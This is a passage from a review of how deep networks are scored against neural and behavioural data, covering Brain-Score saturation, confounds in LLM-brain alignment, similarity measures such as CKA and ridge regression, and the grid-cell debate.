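To decide which models were equivalent, Höfling and colleagues repeatedly drew ten people at random from the ten, allowing repeats, and recalculated the top model's average score each time. This gave a 95 per cent confidence interval for that score, and any model whose average fell inside it counted as equivalent. The rule is generous because some people's data are easier to predict than others', whichever model is used, and this widens the interval. A model could score slightly below the best one in all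 ten people and still count as equivalent. Comparing the two models within each person would be more sensitive.

In almost every brain area, the best models' linear predictivity scores matched or beat the level at which one person's brain predicts another's. Even a small ConvNeXt that ranked low overall reached 101 per cent of that level in one area on the side of the brain. Höfling and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is saturated for this measure.

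However, one person's scan is a noisy predictor of another's, whereas a model's responses contain no scanner noise. A model can therefore predict a person's responses better than another person's scan does, without capturing everything that people share. Predicting each person from the average of the other nine, which cancels much of the noise, gave a substantially higher reference level. The models also left most of the variance unexplained, and in V4 even the best model left 76 per cent unexplained.

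RSA scores did not saturate in this way. The highest-resolution V-JEPA 2 reached 30 to 86 per cent of the brain-to-brain level, depending on the area. Höfling and colleagues propose distinguishing models with tied scores by checking how each model's scores vary across areas.

### Accuracy and neural fit

In 2014, Yamins and colleagues found that networks that recognised objects more accurately also fit neural data better, which suggested that modellers could improve models of the brain by building better object recognisers. In 2018, Schrimpf and colleagues found that this link was weaker among the most accurate networks, and later surveys suggest that it no longer holds.

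Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, began with 104 networks on the Brain-Score website. On all three of its sets of IT recordings, the most accurate networks predicted the neurons less well than some less accurate ones. The team then tested 135 networks on recordings from two other monkeys. These monkeys had looked at different points in each picture, so the recordings showed which parts drove each neuron. Again, the most accurate networks predicted the neurons less well than some less accurate ones. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted them as well as a large ResNet with 84.9 per cent. Self-supervised and adversarial training made no difference.

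The new recordings are detailed but narrow. They cover 95 neurons, all in patches that the researchers had located by their preference for faces, and each monkey saw only 14 pictures. A network could become worse at predicting these neurons without becoming a worse model of IT as a whole.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, enlarged the survey to about 370 networks. Of these, 111 recognised objects as accurately as people and four did so more accurately. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT only about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. On Brain-Score's own data, neural fit rose with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70 per cent and then declined. The trend lines follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, so they show a decline in the best fit achieved, not in every network's fit.

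Linsley and colleagues also split the networks at the turning point and looked for properties that explained neural fit in each group. Accuracy and training set size explained fit among the less accurate networks, but none of the properties they examined, including architecture, depth, number of parameters and type of training data, explained it among the more accurate ones. They infer that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. The null result is weak support for this inference, because the more accurate networks resemble one another in accuracy and often in training, which leaves less variation for any property to explain.

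Their explanation is that accurate networks have learned to rely on features that people ignore, such as backgrounds and watermarks. In an online game called ClickMe, people had marked the parts of photographs that helped them recognise the object. In 2023, Linsley and colleagues trained six networks to label ImageNet photographs and to rely on the parts people had marked. These networks predicted the IT neurons significantly better than the best of the other networks did, in both monkeys. This is good evidence that the problem is what the networks learn, not their architecture. A control that trained networks to attend to the object's outline would show whether people's choices matter or whether ignoring the background is enough.

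### The effect of scale

The networks in these surveys differ in many ways besides accuracy. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, removed much of this variation by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied network size and the number of training images, from one per category up to the full set. They scored each network by linear predictivity for V1, V2, V4 and IT in monkeys, and by how closely its confusions between objects matched those of primates.

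Two curves summarise the results:

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 *C*^(−0.16)

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 *C*^(−0.06)

Here *C* is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and a score of 1 is the best the data allow. The neural score levels off at about half that maximum, while the behavioural score keeps rising towards 1, but very slowly. Halving the remaining behavioural gap would take 2^(1/0.06), or roughly 100,000, times as much computation. The prediction of a perfect behavioural match is therefore an extrapolation far beyond any network in the study.

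Adding data helped more than enlarging the network. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that, with ten times the computation, it is best to train a network about twice the size on about five times as many images. The kind of image also mattered. Networks trained on photographs of places fell below the curve for ImageNet and ecoset, and training on handwritten digits hardly improved the scores. This agrees with Conwell and colleagues' finding about varied images.

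Their neural scores flattened, whereas those in Linsley and colleagues' study fell. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested the same networks and a selection of widely used ones on eight datasets, including electrode recordings, fMRI, and EEG and MEG, which measure the brain's electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. On all eight, neural fit improved with scale and then levelled off, and the more accurate networks still scored slightly higher on average. The evidence therefore supports a plateau more than a general decline. The decline that Linsley and colleagues found may depend on which recordings and networks a survey includes.

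The curves also show how brain-like constraints affect scores. CORnet-S, the recurrent network with one block for each visual area, scored higher than other architectures when training images were scarce. With more images the gap narrowed, and transformers eventually overtook it. Convolutional networks such as ResNets already scored fairly well before any training. A built-in constraint can evidently substitute for experience, which is useful for modelling animals that learn from far less data than a modern network. But its effect on the score shrinks as training increases, so a survey of large, fully trained networks is poorly suited to detecting it.

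### Plateaus that belong to the regression

A plateau may partly come from the measurement. Gokce and colleagues varied the number of images used to fit the regression while leaving the networks unchanged. The score rose steadily on every dataset, by roughly the same amount each time the number of images was multiplied by the same factor, and they judged that this had a larger effect than anything else they varied. For four datasets, the fitted curves level off at a perfect score of 1. That is a long extrapolation, since the measured scores on those datasets were between about 0.25 and 0.46, but it suggests that more data for the regression would raise them.

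The earlier limit of 0.48 therefore depends on the recordings as well as the networks. Gokce and Schrimpf fitted their V4 and IT regressions to about 2,300 images and their V1 and V2 regressions to fewer than 300. With larger recordings, the same networks might have plateaued at a higher score.

The form of the mapping also affects the score. Gokce and colleagues replaced the ordinary regression with a small attention module shared by all the people or monkeys in a dataset, followed by a separate linear step for each individual. This raised the score from 0.80 to 0.85 on one set of monkey recordings and from 0.69 to 0.72 on the Natural Scenes Dataset, but lowered it on two of the EEG and MEG datasets. The new mapping also used less than a tenth as many fitted parameters as the regression.

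Training the network itself on neural recordings had a small effect by comparison. A vision transformer's average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The gains usually carried over to other datasets. Five of the eight datasets use pictures from the same collection, so familiar images could explain some of the benefit, but not all of it, because training on the Natural Scenes Dataset also improved scores on EEG recordings made with different pictures.

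### What the models have in common

Very different networks would score alike if they had learned many of the same features and those features produced most of the score. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found evidence for this in networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that recurred across networks also best matched human fMRI. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions hardly changed its similarity to the brain. The measure may contribute to this result, because some forms of RSA give little weight to dimensions along which responses vary only slightly.

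Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked what the shared dimensions contain. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects from 1,854 categories to 162 models. For each model, they made a table of how similarly it treated every pair of photographs, then broke the table down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more. One dimension might give large weights to animals, for example, and another to red things.

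The researchers then paired the dimensions of every two models, one to one, to make the total agreement as high as possible. The universality of dimension *k* in model *m* is its average agreement with its partners in the other models:

*U*(*m*, *k*) = (1/161) Σ cos²(*w*, *w*′)

where *w* is the dimension's list of weights and *w*′ is its partner's list in each of the other 161 models. A further step corrects for chance agreement. The result would be 1 for a dimension that recurs perfectly in every model and 0 for one that recurs no more than chance.

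The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeated runs on the same model typically agreed at 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimensions therefore vary considerably between models. Volunteers looked at the photographs with the largest weights on a dimension and said what the photographs had in common. They found no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions and 4 per cent of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions grouped objects by meaning, such as food or household items.

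Models with more universal dimensions predicted neurons in macaque IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 162 models. They also matched people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures more closely, with a correlation of 0.76. A model's ImageNet accuracy and number of parameters were unrelated to its universality.

Part of these correlations may come from the 25 Taskonomy networks, which were trained on indoor scenes and had very low universality. Taskonomy networks also had the lowest brain scores in the survey by Höfling and colleagues. If they predict macaque IT as poorly, they would strengthen the correlation whatever the relationship among the other 137 models.

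Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Their evidence is best for architecture, where they compared 64 models trained on the same task and images. Several of the other comparisons had fewer than ten models, too few to rule out a moderate effect. However, among the Taskonomy networks, which share an architecture and a training set, those trained to classify objects or scenes had more universal dimensions than those trained on tasks such as removing noise from an image.

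### Disagreement between measures

In the V4 scores above, ConvNeXt-large and TimeSformer are level by RSA, but ConvNeXt-large explains nearly three times as much variance by regression. If a survey used only one of these measures, its conclusion about the two models would depend on which one it used.

The disagreement extends beyond this pair. *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) analysed Brain-Score's vision results together with other measures of likeness to humans. Across the 80 models with complete results, the correlation between pairs of measures averaged only 0.198, and some neural and behavioural scores were negatively correlated. One of the other measures, which compares the parts of an image that people and models rely on, had no significant correlation with any other.

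A platform that publishes a single ranking has to combine such measures somehow. By 2024 Brain-Score had grown from the six benchmarks of 2020 to 51 metrics, and its overall score was the plain average of a neural and a behavioural score. This gives the two equal weight on paper, but whichever varies more between models has more influence on the ranking. Three invented models illustrate the problem:

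| Model | Neural score | Behavioural score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

The behavioural scores are five times as spread out as the neural ones, so the average ranks the models in the behavioural order (C, B, A), which is the reverse of the neural order. If we average the models' ranks instead, all three tie.

Ahlert and colleagues found the same imbalance in the real ranking, which mostly reflected behaviour. Behavioural scores explained 95.25 per cent of the variance in the overall score, and neural scores explained 33.33 per cent. These figures add to more than 100 because the two kinds of score are correlated. The top two models in the overall ranking were only 71st and 75th on neural scores.

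They tried two alternatives. Rescaling every metric to the same mean and spread before averaging gave a ranking that had a correlation of 0.92 with the original. Averaging each model's ranks gave a correlation of 0.47. That is a large change for anyone who wants to know which model is best or which property goes with a high rank, though they describe the differences as not dramatic. Neither alternative is clearly right, because rescaled scores shift whenever someone submits a new model, and ranks discard the size of the differences between models.

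The platform, which has a public leaderboard, has continued to grow. In 2025, Linsley and colleagues described it as open to submissions from anyone, with private data from dozens of neural and behavioural experiments. Using more experiments makes a ranking harder to game, but researchers must still decide how much each one should count.

### Confounded designs and tied scores

In most surveys, the models differ in several ways at once. The most accurate networks also tend to be newer, larger and trained on more internet data, so any of these differences could explain a correlation between accuracy and neural fit. Models from one family also share code, data and training methods. Of the 47 models that Höfling and colleagues surveyed, 26 belong to the Taskonomy family, and treating those 26 as independent would exaggerate how much the survey shows about training tasks in general.

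Matched pairs within a survey are more informative. The two ResNet-50s in the V4 table that learned to label objects have the same basic architecture and similar tasks, but one trained on ImageNet and the other on indoor scenes. The ImageNet network explained 19 per cent of the variance and the other explained 11 per cent. That fits the idea that varied images matter, although the training methods may have differed too. The networks that Gokce and Schrimpf trained provide many closer comparisons, but few laboratories have the computing power to train so many.

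If two networks both reach the plateau, their scores give no reason to prefer either one, however carefully the researchers matched them. For example, a survey based on linear predictivity would have ranked Margalit and colleagues' topographic network equal to its unconstrained control, even though the two networks' maps clearly differ.

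## Experiments on what a brain score measures

When very different networks get the same score, the reason may lie in the test. Some researchers have therefore started testing the benchmarks instead of the models. They change the pictures, replace a language model with a few trivial features, or replace the brain with a system they already understand.

### Backgrounds in the IT benchmark

Brain-Score's original IT benchmark is supposed to measure how well a network models object recognition. Its pictures show objects on unrelated backgrounds, so the background doesn't help identify the object. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested whether the background helps predict the neurons' responses.

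They fitted the usual regression on most of the pictures and tested it on 168 new pairs. The two pictures in a pair showed the same object from the same angle on different backgrounds. The network received either the picture the monkey had seen, as a control, or the other picture in the pair. Swapping the pictures cut the explained variance by more than half in all four networks tested.

The background therefore contributes a good deal to the score, but the drop exaggerates how much, because the new background also adds error to the prediction. Suppose a neuron's response is the sum of an object signal and an equally strong background signal, and a network captures both perfectly. On the original picture, the squared correlation is 1. After the swap, the prediction contains the right object signal and the wrong background signal, so the correlation is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. The score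 falls by 75 per cent, although the background accounts for only half of the response. By the same arithmetic, a background share of 29 per cent would halve the score.

If IT neurons respond to backgrounds, a good model of them should too, so the networks may still be accurate models of IT. But the experiment undermines the use of the score as a measure of object recognition. Malhotra and Bowers add that even the score left after the swap may not come from the object's shape, which people mainly rely on. The two pictures also share the object's texture, which many networks rely on instead.

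### Sentences from the same passage

Language benchmarks have a similar problem. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, a transformer trained to predict the next word, accounted for all the explainable variance in one set. Models that predicted the next word better were better at predicting the brain recordings, and even untrained transformers scored surprisingly well. The team concluded that prediction shapes how the brain understands language, and that the transformer architecture may be brain-like.

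Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same recordings in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*. Their first objection is that the 2021 study assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence usually had neighbours from the same passage in the training set. Brain activity changes slowly, and recordings made close together resemble each other partly for reasons unrelated to the text. A model can therefore raise its score just by treating neighbouring sentences alike.

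To see how much this matters, Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that contains no information about language. It gives each passage features that no other passage shares, and makes the features of neighbouring sentences similar. With random splits, the baseline predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL, or better, in all three datasets. When the team instead held back whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, the baseline's score necessarily dropped to zero, while GPT-2 XL's score fell but stayed significantly higher.

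The baseline succeeds partly because of slow drift and partly because neighbouring sentences tend to be about the same thing. Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects with these datasets. Either way, a high score under random splits doesn't require a model of language.

The choice of split also reversed some conclusions. In the dataset with passages, the layers of GPT-2 XL that scored best under random splits tended to score worst when whole passages were held out. Among models that use context, the link between next-word prediction and brain prediction was no longer significant in any dataset when each model was scored in the way that suited it best.

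That last condition matters because a language model produces activity for every token, whereas a scanner may give only one measurement per sentence. Keeping only the last token's activity puts bidirectional models, which read in both directions, at a disadvantage. In the passage dataset, forward-only models did significantly better in 51 per cent of comparisons with this method, but in fewer than 10 per cent when the team averaged or summed the activity across tokens.

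### Position and word rate

Some confounds remain even with a cleaner split. Hadidi and colleagues built a second baseline from two simple properties of the text: position, such as whether a sentence comes first or third in its passage, and word rate, the number of words in each sentence or scan. For the passage dataset, they added GloVe, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context.

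They then calculated how much of the language model's success the baseline could account for:

share = 1 − (*R*²₍both₎ − *R*²₍baseline₎) / *R*²₍model₎

For example, if the baseline explains 5 per cent of the variance, the language model 6 per cent, and the two together 6.5 per cent, then the model adds 1.5 points to the baseline. That is a quarter of the model's 6 points, so the baseline accounts for the other 75 per cent of what the model explains. The table gives the actual shares for GPT-2 XL, along with those for the baseline that treats neighbouring sentences alike.

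| Recordings | Neighbouring-sentence baseline, random splits | Position and word-rate baseline, whole passages or stories held back |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading short passages | over 80% | over 85% (with GloVe) |
| Electrodes on the brain, 5 people reading sentences | over 50% | over 80% (position only) |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The figure for stories is the least reliable because the formula divides by the variance GPT-2 XL explained, which was almost zero there.

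For an untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate accounted for more than 98 per cent of the brain score in every dataset. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, explain how a network with random weights can encode these properties. One of its standard operations gives each token's activity a slightly positive average, so longer sentences get larger totals when the analyst sums the activity across tokens. The network also adds a fixed random pattern for each position in the text, which makes activity similar for sentences in the same position. The high scores of untrained transformers are therefore poor evidence that the architecture processes language as the brain does.

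The case against trained models is weaker. A baseline that explains the same variance as a model may do so because it is correlated with something more interesting. In the electrode data, activity at many sites rises over the course of a sentence, and the original study attributed this to the building up of meaning. A word's position in the sentence would predict that rise whatever its cause. A model with thousands of features is also more likely than a baseline with a handful to overfit a few hundred sentences, which makes the model's added value look smaller than it is.

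The results also cover only three small datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies that used other language recordings and found random splits in only one. Studies with longer stories and more data have often found that better next-word predictors also predict brain activity better. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* found that the correlations with fMRI survived a reduction in the number of model dimensions and were specific to models trained on human language, which is another reason not to dismiss trained models.

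### Prediction and response profiles

A model could genuinely predict brain activity and still be organised differently from the brain. One way to check is to compare the model's scores across all the recording sites, called its response profile, with a profile calculated from the brain data.

*Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (Jia, 2026) tested prediction and profiles separately. The study used eight small language models and neural recordings from people following films, a podcast or spoken stories. It compared each model with controls such as random features, features shifted in time, and the model's own features with the word order shuffled. Of 432 combinations of dataset, model, layer and language property, 67 predicted the recordings better than the strongest control.

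The profiles did worse, with an average similarity to the brain's profiles of 0.10 to 0.12 in the three datasets, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for the best control. Jia concludes that language models are useful for predicting neural activity, but that this does not establish a shared organisation. An earlier paper, *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), reached a similar conclusion and attributed the apparent matches to the controls.

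The distinction is a good one, but these data are a weak test of it. Beating the best of many controls is hard, because a model exactly as good as each of nine controls would come first only one time in ten. More seriously, the models hardly predicted the recordings at all. Only 5,541 of 11,232 raw scores (49 per cent) were above zero, about what chance would give, although Jia describes positive prediction as widespread. The average correlations across participants were 0.006, 0.003 and almost exactly zero, and none differed reliably from zero. The study therefore can't show whether a model that predicts the brain well would also match its profile.

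### Replacing the brain with a known network

Nobody knows which model of a brain is right, so it is hard to tell when a benchmark favors the wrong one. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, avoided this problem by replacing the brain with artificial networks whose architectures were known. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of a target network and tested how well six candidate networks predicted the recordings. One candidate had the same architecture as the target but, in nearly every case, different starting weights. If the benchmark can identify architectures, that candidate should score highest.

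With linear predictivity, the network with the correct architecture usually scored highest. But for several layers of three of the targets, a network with the wrong architecture had the highest median score. In one case, the recurrent network CORnet-S was the best match for ResNet-18, which has no recurrent connections. A neuroscientist who got the same scores from a real brain might have concluded that the brain used recurrence.

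Han and colleagues also tried centred kernel alignment (CKA), a relative of RSA. CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, though sometimes by a small margin. The margins grew when the team used all the target's units instead of 3,000.

These conditions were easy because the targets had no noise and the right answer was always among the candidates. In a harder test, the team left out the targets' exact architectures and compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three targets, to see whether the scores could at least distinguish the two families. On many layers, neither measure showed a significant difference between them, because scores varied so much within each family.

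The pictures also affected the result. Han and colleagues measured how clearly a score singles out the right architecture with an index:

index = (*s*₍same₎ − *s*₍different₎) / (*s*₍same₎ + *s*₍different₎)

Here *s*₍same₎ is the score of the matching architecture and *s*₍different₎ is the average score of the others. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give an index of 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and rendered objects than for the texture and noise images that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2, even in the early layers that correspond to those areas.

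Two networks with different architectures can compute nearly the same thing, and a measure of responses should then rate them as similar. A network with the wrong architecture can therefore score high even when the benchmark is working correctly, so a high score isn't enough to infer the architecture. On real recordings from V2, V4 and IT, the networks' scores were again nearly tied. V1 was the only area where one design, networks with a built-in V1 layer, clearly scored best.

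Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test with behaviour. They fitted 20 vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three objects was the odd one out. They then used each model to generate artificial judgements and fitted all 20 models to those judgements. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data.

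### Data built to score well

Another way to test a similarity measure is to try to produce a high score artificially. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random numbers and gradually adjusted them to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys. As they did so, they checked whether a simple classifier could read the task from the artificial data as well as from the neurons. In two of the five datasets, for example, the monkey had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots, and the classifier had to identify which.

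Data with a high score could still contain less information about the task than the recordings did. In one dataset, this happened even with a CKA score close to the maximum of 1. The same was true of ordinary regression without held-out data. Ridge regression tested on held-out conditions had the same problem at some penalty strengths.

Cloos and colleagues also found no general threshold for a good score. They looked for the score at which the artificial data carried about 90 per cent of the task information. For angular Procrustes, a measure that rotates one set of responses to fit another without stretching it, this score was about 0.5 in one dataset and 0.8 in another. In the first dataset, it ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across different measures.

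The explanation lies in how each measure treats directions with little variance. Take a set of recordings, find its principal components, and replace component *k* with random noise of the same variance. If *λ* stands for the variance of each component, the similarity between the original and the damaged version is approximately

CKA ≈ 1 − *λ*ₖ² / Σ*λ*²

NBS ≈ 1 − *λ*ₖ / Σ*λ*

where NBS is normalised Bures similarity, a measure closely related to both of the others. The angular Procrustes score is 1 − (2/π) arccos(NBS). If a dataset has just two components, with variances of 9 and 1, the formulas give these scores:

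| Component replaced with noise | CKA | NBS | Angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (variance 1) | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Strong (variance 9) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

CKA squares the variances, so the strong component counts 81 times as much as the weak one. If the weak component carries the task, CKA therefore gives a score of 0.99 to data that contains no task information.

This seems at odds with the tests by Han and colleagues, in which CKA identified architectures better than regression did, but the two studies tested the measures on different tasks. Networks with the same architecture may resemble each other most in their strongest components. If so, a measure that concentrates on those components would identify the architecture well but miss a weak signal.

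Some measures are also stricter than others. When Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once, data with an angular Procrustes score of 0.9 always scored above 0.9 on ordinary regression, but data with a regression score of 0.9 could have a wide range of Procrustes scores. Similarly, Margalit and colleagues' topographic network improved on one-to-one mapping but not on linear predictivity.

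Optimised noise is an extreme case because it does not have to perform a task. A network trained to recognise objects must carry information about them, so it is less likely than noise to score highly without that information. It could still carry the information in a different form from the brain, and the score would not necessarily show the difference.

### How variance affects a regression score

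Linear regression can ignore any unit that doesn't improve its predictions. With a ridge penalty, though, the fit depends on how strongly a model expresses information as well as on what information it contains.

Suppose that a neuron's response is a signal with a variance of 1. Two models each have one unit that copies the signal exactly, apart from its scale. The unit's variance is 10 in model A and 0.1 in model B. If the regression averages its squared error over the images and has a penalty of *k*, a unit with variance *v* recovers a fraction *v*/(*v* + *k*) of the signal. With *k* = 1, the results are:

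| | Variance | Fraction of signal recovered | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10/11 = 0.91 | 1 − 0.09² = 0.99 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1/1.1 = 0.09 | 1 − 0.91² = 0.17 |

The two models contain the same information, but Model B scores badly because its signal is faint. Scaling that signal to the size of the neuron's response requires a large weight, and the penalty discourages large weights.

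In a case this simple, an analyst could avoid the problem by lowering the penalty or by scoring with a correlation, which does not depend on scale. Real models have hundreds or thousands of directions, and the regression applies a single penalty to all of them. A penalty low enough to recover a faint signal may also let the regression fit noise. The penalty also lowers the correlation, because it shrinks some directions more than others and so distorts the prediction's shape as well as its size.

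Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, extend this reasoning to whole networks. They split a model's responses into independent directions and write the prediction error as a sum over them:

error = Σ *W*ᵢ*E*ᵢ, where *E*ᵢ = [1/(1 − *γ*)] × [*κ*/(*pλ*ᵢ + *κ*)]²

*W*ᵢ is the share of the neural responses that lies along direction *i*, so it measures how well the model's directions align with the brain's responses. *E*ᵢ is the proportion of that share the regression fails to predict. *E*ᵢ depends on the direction's strength *λ*ᵢ, the number of training images *p* and an effective penalty *κ*. The factor containing *γ* is the same for every direction and reflects the extra error from a limited sample of images.

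The second bracket is the shortfall from the example. It equals 1/11, as for model A, when *pλ*ᵢ is ten times *κ*, and 1/1.1, as for model B, when *pλ*ᵢ is a tenth of *κ*. The weaker a direction is, the more images it takes to make the shortfall small.

The effective penalty comes from the equation

*κ* = *α* + *κ* Σ *λ*ᵢ/(*pλ*ᵢ + *κ*)

where *α* is the penalty that the analyst sets. When a model has more directions than there are training images, *κ* is above zero even if *α* is not. With 1,000 equally strong directions and 600 images, for example, the equation gives *κ* = 400*λ*, and the regression recovers only 60 per cent of the signal along each direction. Setting the ridge penalty to zero thus doesn't remove the advantage of strong directions. Canatar and colleagues themselves used a penalty of only 10⁻¹⁴.

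They tested their formula by using 516 layers from 32 networks to predict recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. The calculated errors closely matched the measured ones, with an *R*² of 0.97 for V4 and IT and 0.90 for V1 and V2. The theory assumes noise-free neurons and many images, but the V1 and V2 data had only 135 images.

It also shows how two models can get the same score in different ways. A total error of 0.4 could come from 4 directions that each contribute 0.1 or from 40 that each contribute 0.01. Canatar and colleagues found this kind of difference between ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The two predicted neurons in V2, V4 and IT about equally well, but the adversarially trained networks' errors were concentrated in fewer directions. Model rankings may also depend on the size of the dataset, because a model whose useful directions are weak gains more from additional images.

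The theory can separate the effects of variance and alignment with the brain. Canatar and colleagues combined the strengths *λ*ᵢ from a trained ResNet-50 with the alignments *W*ᵢ from an untrained one, and vice versa, then calculated each combination's error in IT. The alignments from the trained network gave a low error with either set of strengths. Training therefore improves the score mainly by bringing the network's directions closer to those of the neurons.

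That is evidence against the strongest version of a complaint in the position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, which argues that research using regression scores has mostly rediscovered general properties of regression. Those properties do influence the scores, but they can't explain why training helps so much in IT. Effective dimensionality, which depends on the strengths alone, was a poor guide to prediction error in these data.

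Language models also have high-variance directions that add little to predictions of brain responses. Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, searched each model for the smallest set of directions that predicted people's brain responses to speech as well as the full model did. They needed only 1 to 3 per cent of the original dimensions, an average of 20 for recordings of people listening to a podcast. They generally needed hundreds when they used the model's highest-variance directions instead.

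The useful directions also worked for people whose recordings were not used to find them, so they are not specific to one person's data. But every listener heard the same words at the same moments. Confounds such as word rate would also occupy a few dimensions and carry over between listeners, so a small shared space could contain meaning, timing or both.

### Grid cells and the choice of target

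The dispute over grid cells is about whether models with excellent scores were brain-like for the wrong reason. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, an area involved in navigation. Each fires when the animal is at any of many places in a room, and these places form a triangular lattice. Researchers have modelled grid cells with recurrent networks trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's speed and direction.

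In 2021, Nayebi and colleagues compared many such networks with recordings from entorhinal cortex. The best networks predicted the recordings almost up to the noise ceiling, including the area's less regular neurons as well as its grid cells. Some trained path integrators also have units with lattice-like maps. An obvious interpretation is that the need to track position gives rise to grid cells in both networks and animals.

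Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) challenged that interpretation in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained large numbers of networks with different design choices. Most learned to track position, but few developed grid-like units. Whether grids formed depended mainly on how the designer encoded the correct position. The networks with grids were trained to output the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds around one spot in the room. Grids formed when each place cell's response was a central bump of suitable width surrounded by a shallow trough, but not when the target was a plain bump or a pair of coordinates.

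The width of the bump also determined the spacing of the lattice, so the designer had in effect chosen the spacing. Animals have grid cells with several spacings. When Schaeffer and colleagues made the simulated place cells more realistic, with a mixture of widths and more than one preferred spot per cell, the grids disappeared.

A 2019 theory by Sorscher and colleagues explains why the trough matters. If place cells cover the room evenly, a network can build up their activity efficiently from waves, much as a sound can be built from pure tones. Plain bumps consist mostly of very long waves, which do not make a lattice. Adding a trough suppresses the longest waves and leaves one dominant wavelength, whose length depends on the bump's width. Waves of that length can run in any direction across the room. When units cannot have negative activity, the favoured combination is three waves at 60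 degrees to one another, which add up to a triangular lattice.

Sorscher and colleagues used this theory in their reply to Schaeffer's team, also in 2022. They argue that grids appear reliably in the conditions where the theory predicts them, and not in others. In their view, the success rate was low because Schaeffer's team ran most of the simulations in conditions where the theory predicts no grids, so the low rate does not show that grids are fragile.

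The reply is convincing about robustness, because the proportion of successes in a sweep depends on which settings the researchers include. But it does not support the simple claim that path integration alone produces grid cells, because the theory also requires a particular kind of target and units without negative activity. The remaining disagreement is over whether the signals that shape entorhinal cortex during learning have a trough around each peak. Recordings of those signals could answer that question, but a better regression score could not, because a network predicts grid cells equally well whether its lattice came from the task or from the designer's choice of target.

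## What a match with the brain entitles one to conclude

If a network predicts activity in a brain area well, a researcher could conclude that the network is a useful predictor, that it represents much of the same information as the area, or that it works by the same mechanism. The score directly supports only the first conclusion. In the grid-cell studies, networks predicted the recordings almost up to the noise ceiling, yet researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

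### Prediction without manipulation

In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), the best-known critique of brain scores, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues distinguish prediction-based experiments from controlled ones. In a prediction-based experiment, the pictures vary in many ways at once, and a model gets one score for how well it predicts the responses to all of them. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one property of the pictures and compares the results.

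The properties of natural objects are correlated. Faces, for example, share colours and textures as well as a shape. A network that relies on texture could therefore predict the activity of neurons that respond to shape, and its overall score would not reveal the mismatch. Showing the same objects as photographs and as line drawings would help distinguish the two, because a drawing keeps the shape and removes most of the texture.

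Brain-Score already included data of this kind, from a 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, but it averaged the results across conditions. Suppose one model scores 0.8 for agreement with people on photographs and 0.2 on drawings, while another scores 0.5 on both. Both average 0.5, although the first model's agreement with people on photographs depends on something the drawings lack.

Comparing many models does not show which properties of the pictures produced the differences in their scores, even if two models differ in only one respect.

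Bowers and colleagues go further and argue that deep networks account for "almost no results from psychological research". That is probably too strong, since their own later article gives examples of success, including networks that reproduce human illusions of gloss when trained without labels, but not when trained with them. However, their argument about confounds does not depend on the number of such successes.

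### The exchange with the Brain-Score group

Several of Brain-Score's developers replied in *Let's move forward* (DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, 2023), objecting that the critics dispute the leading models without producing better ones. They consider it unconstructive to build a separate model for each phenomenon, and they plan to add new comparisons between models and people to Brain-Score.

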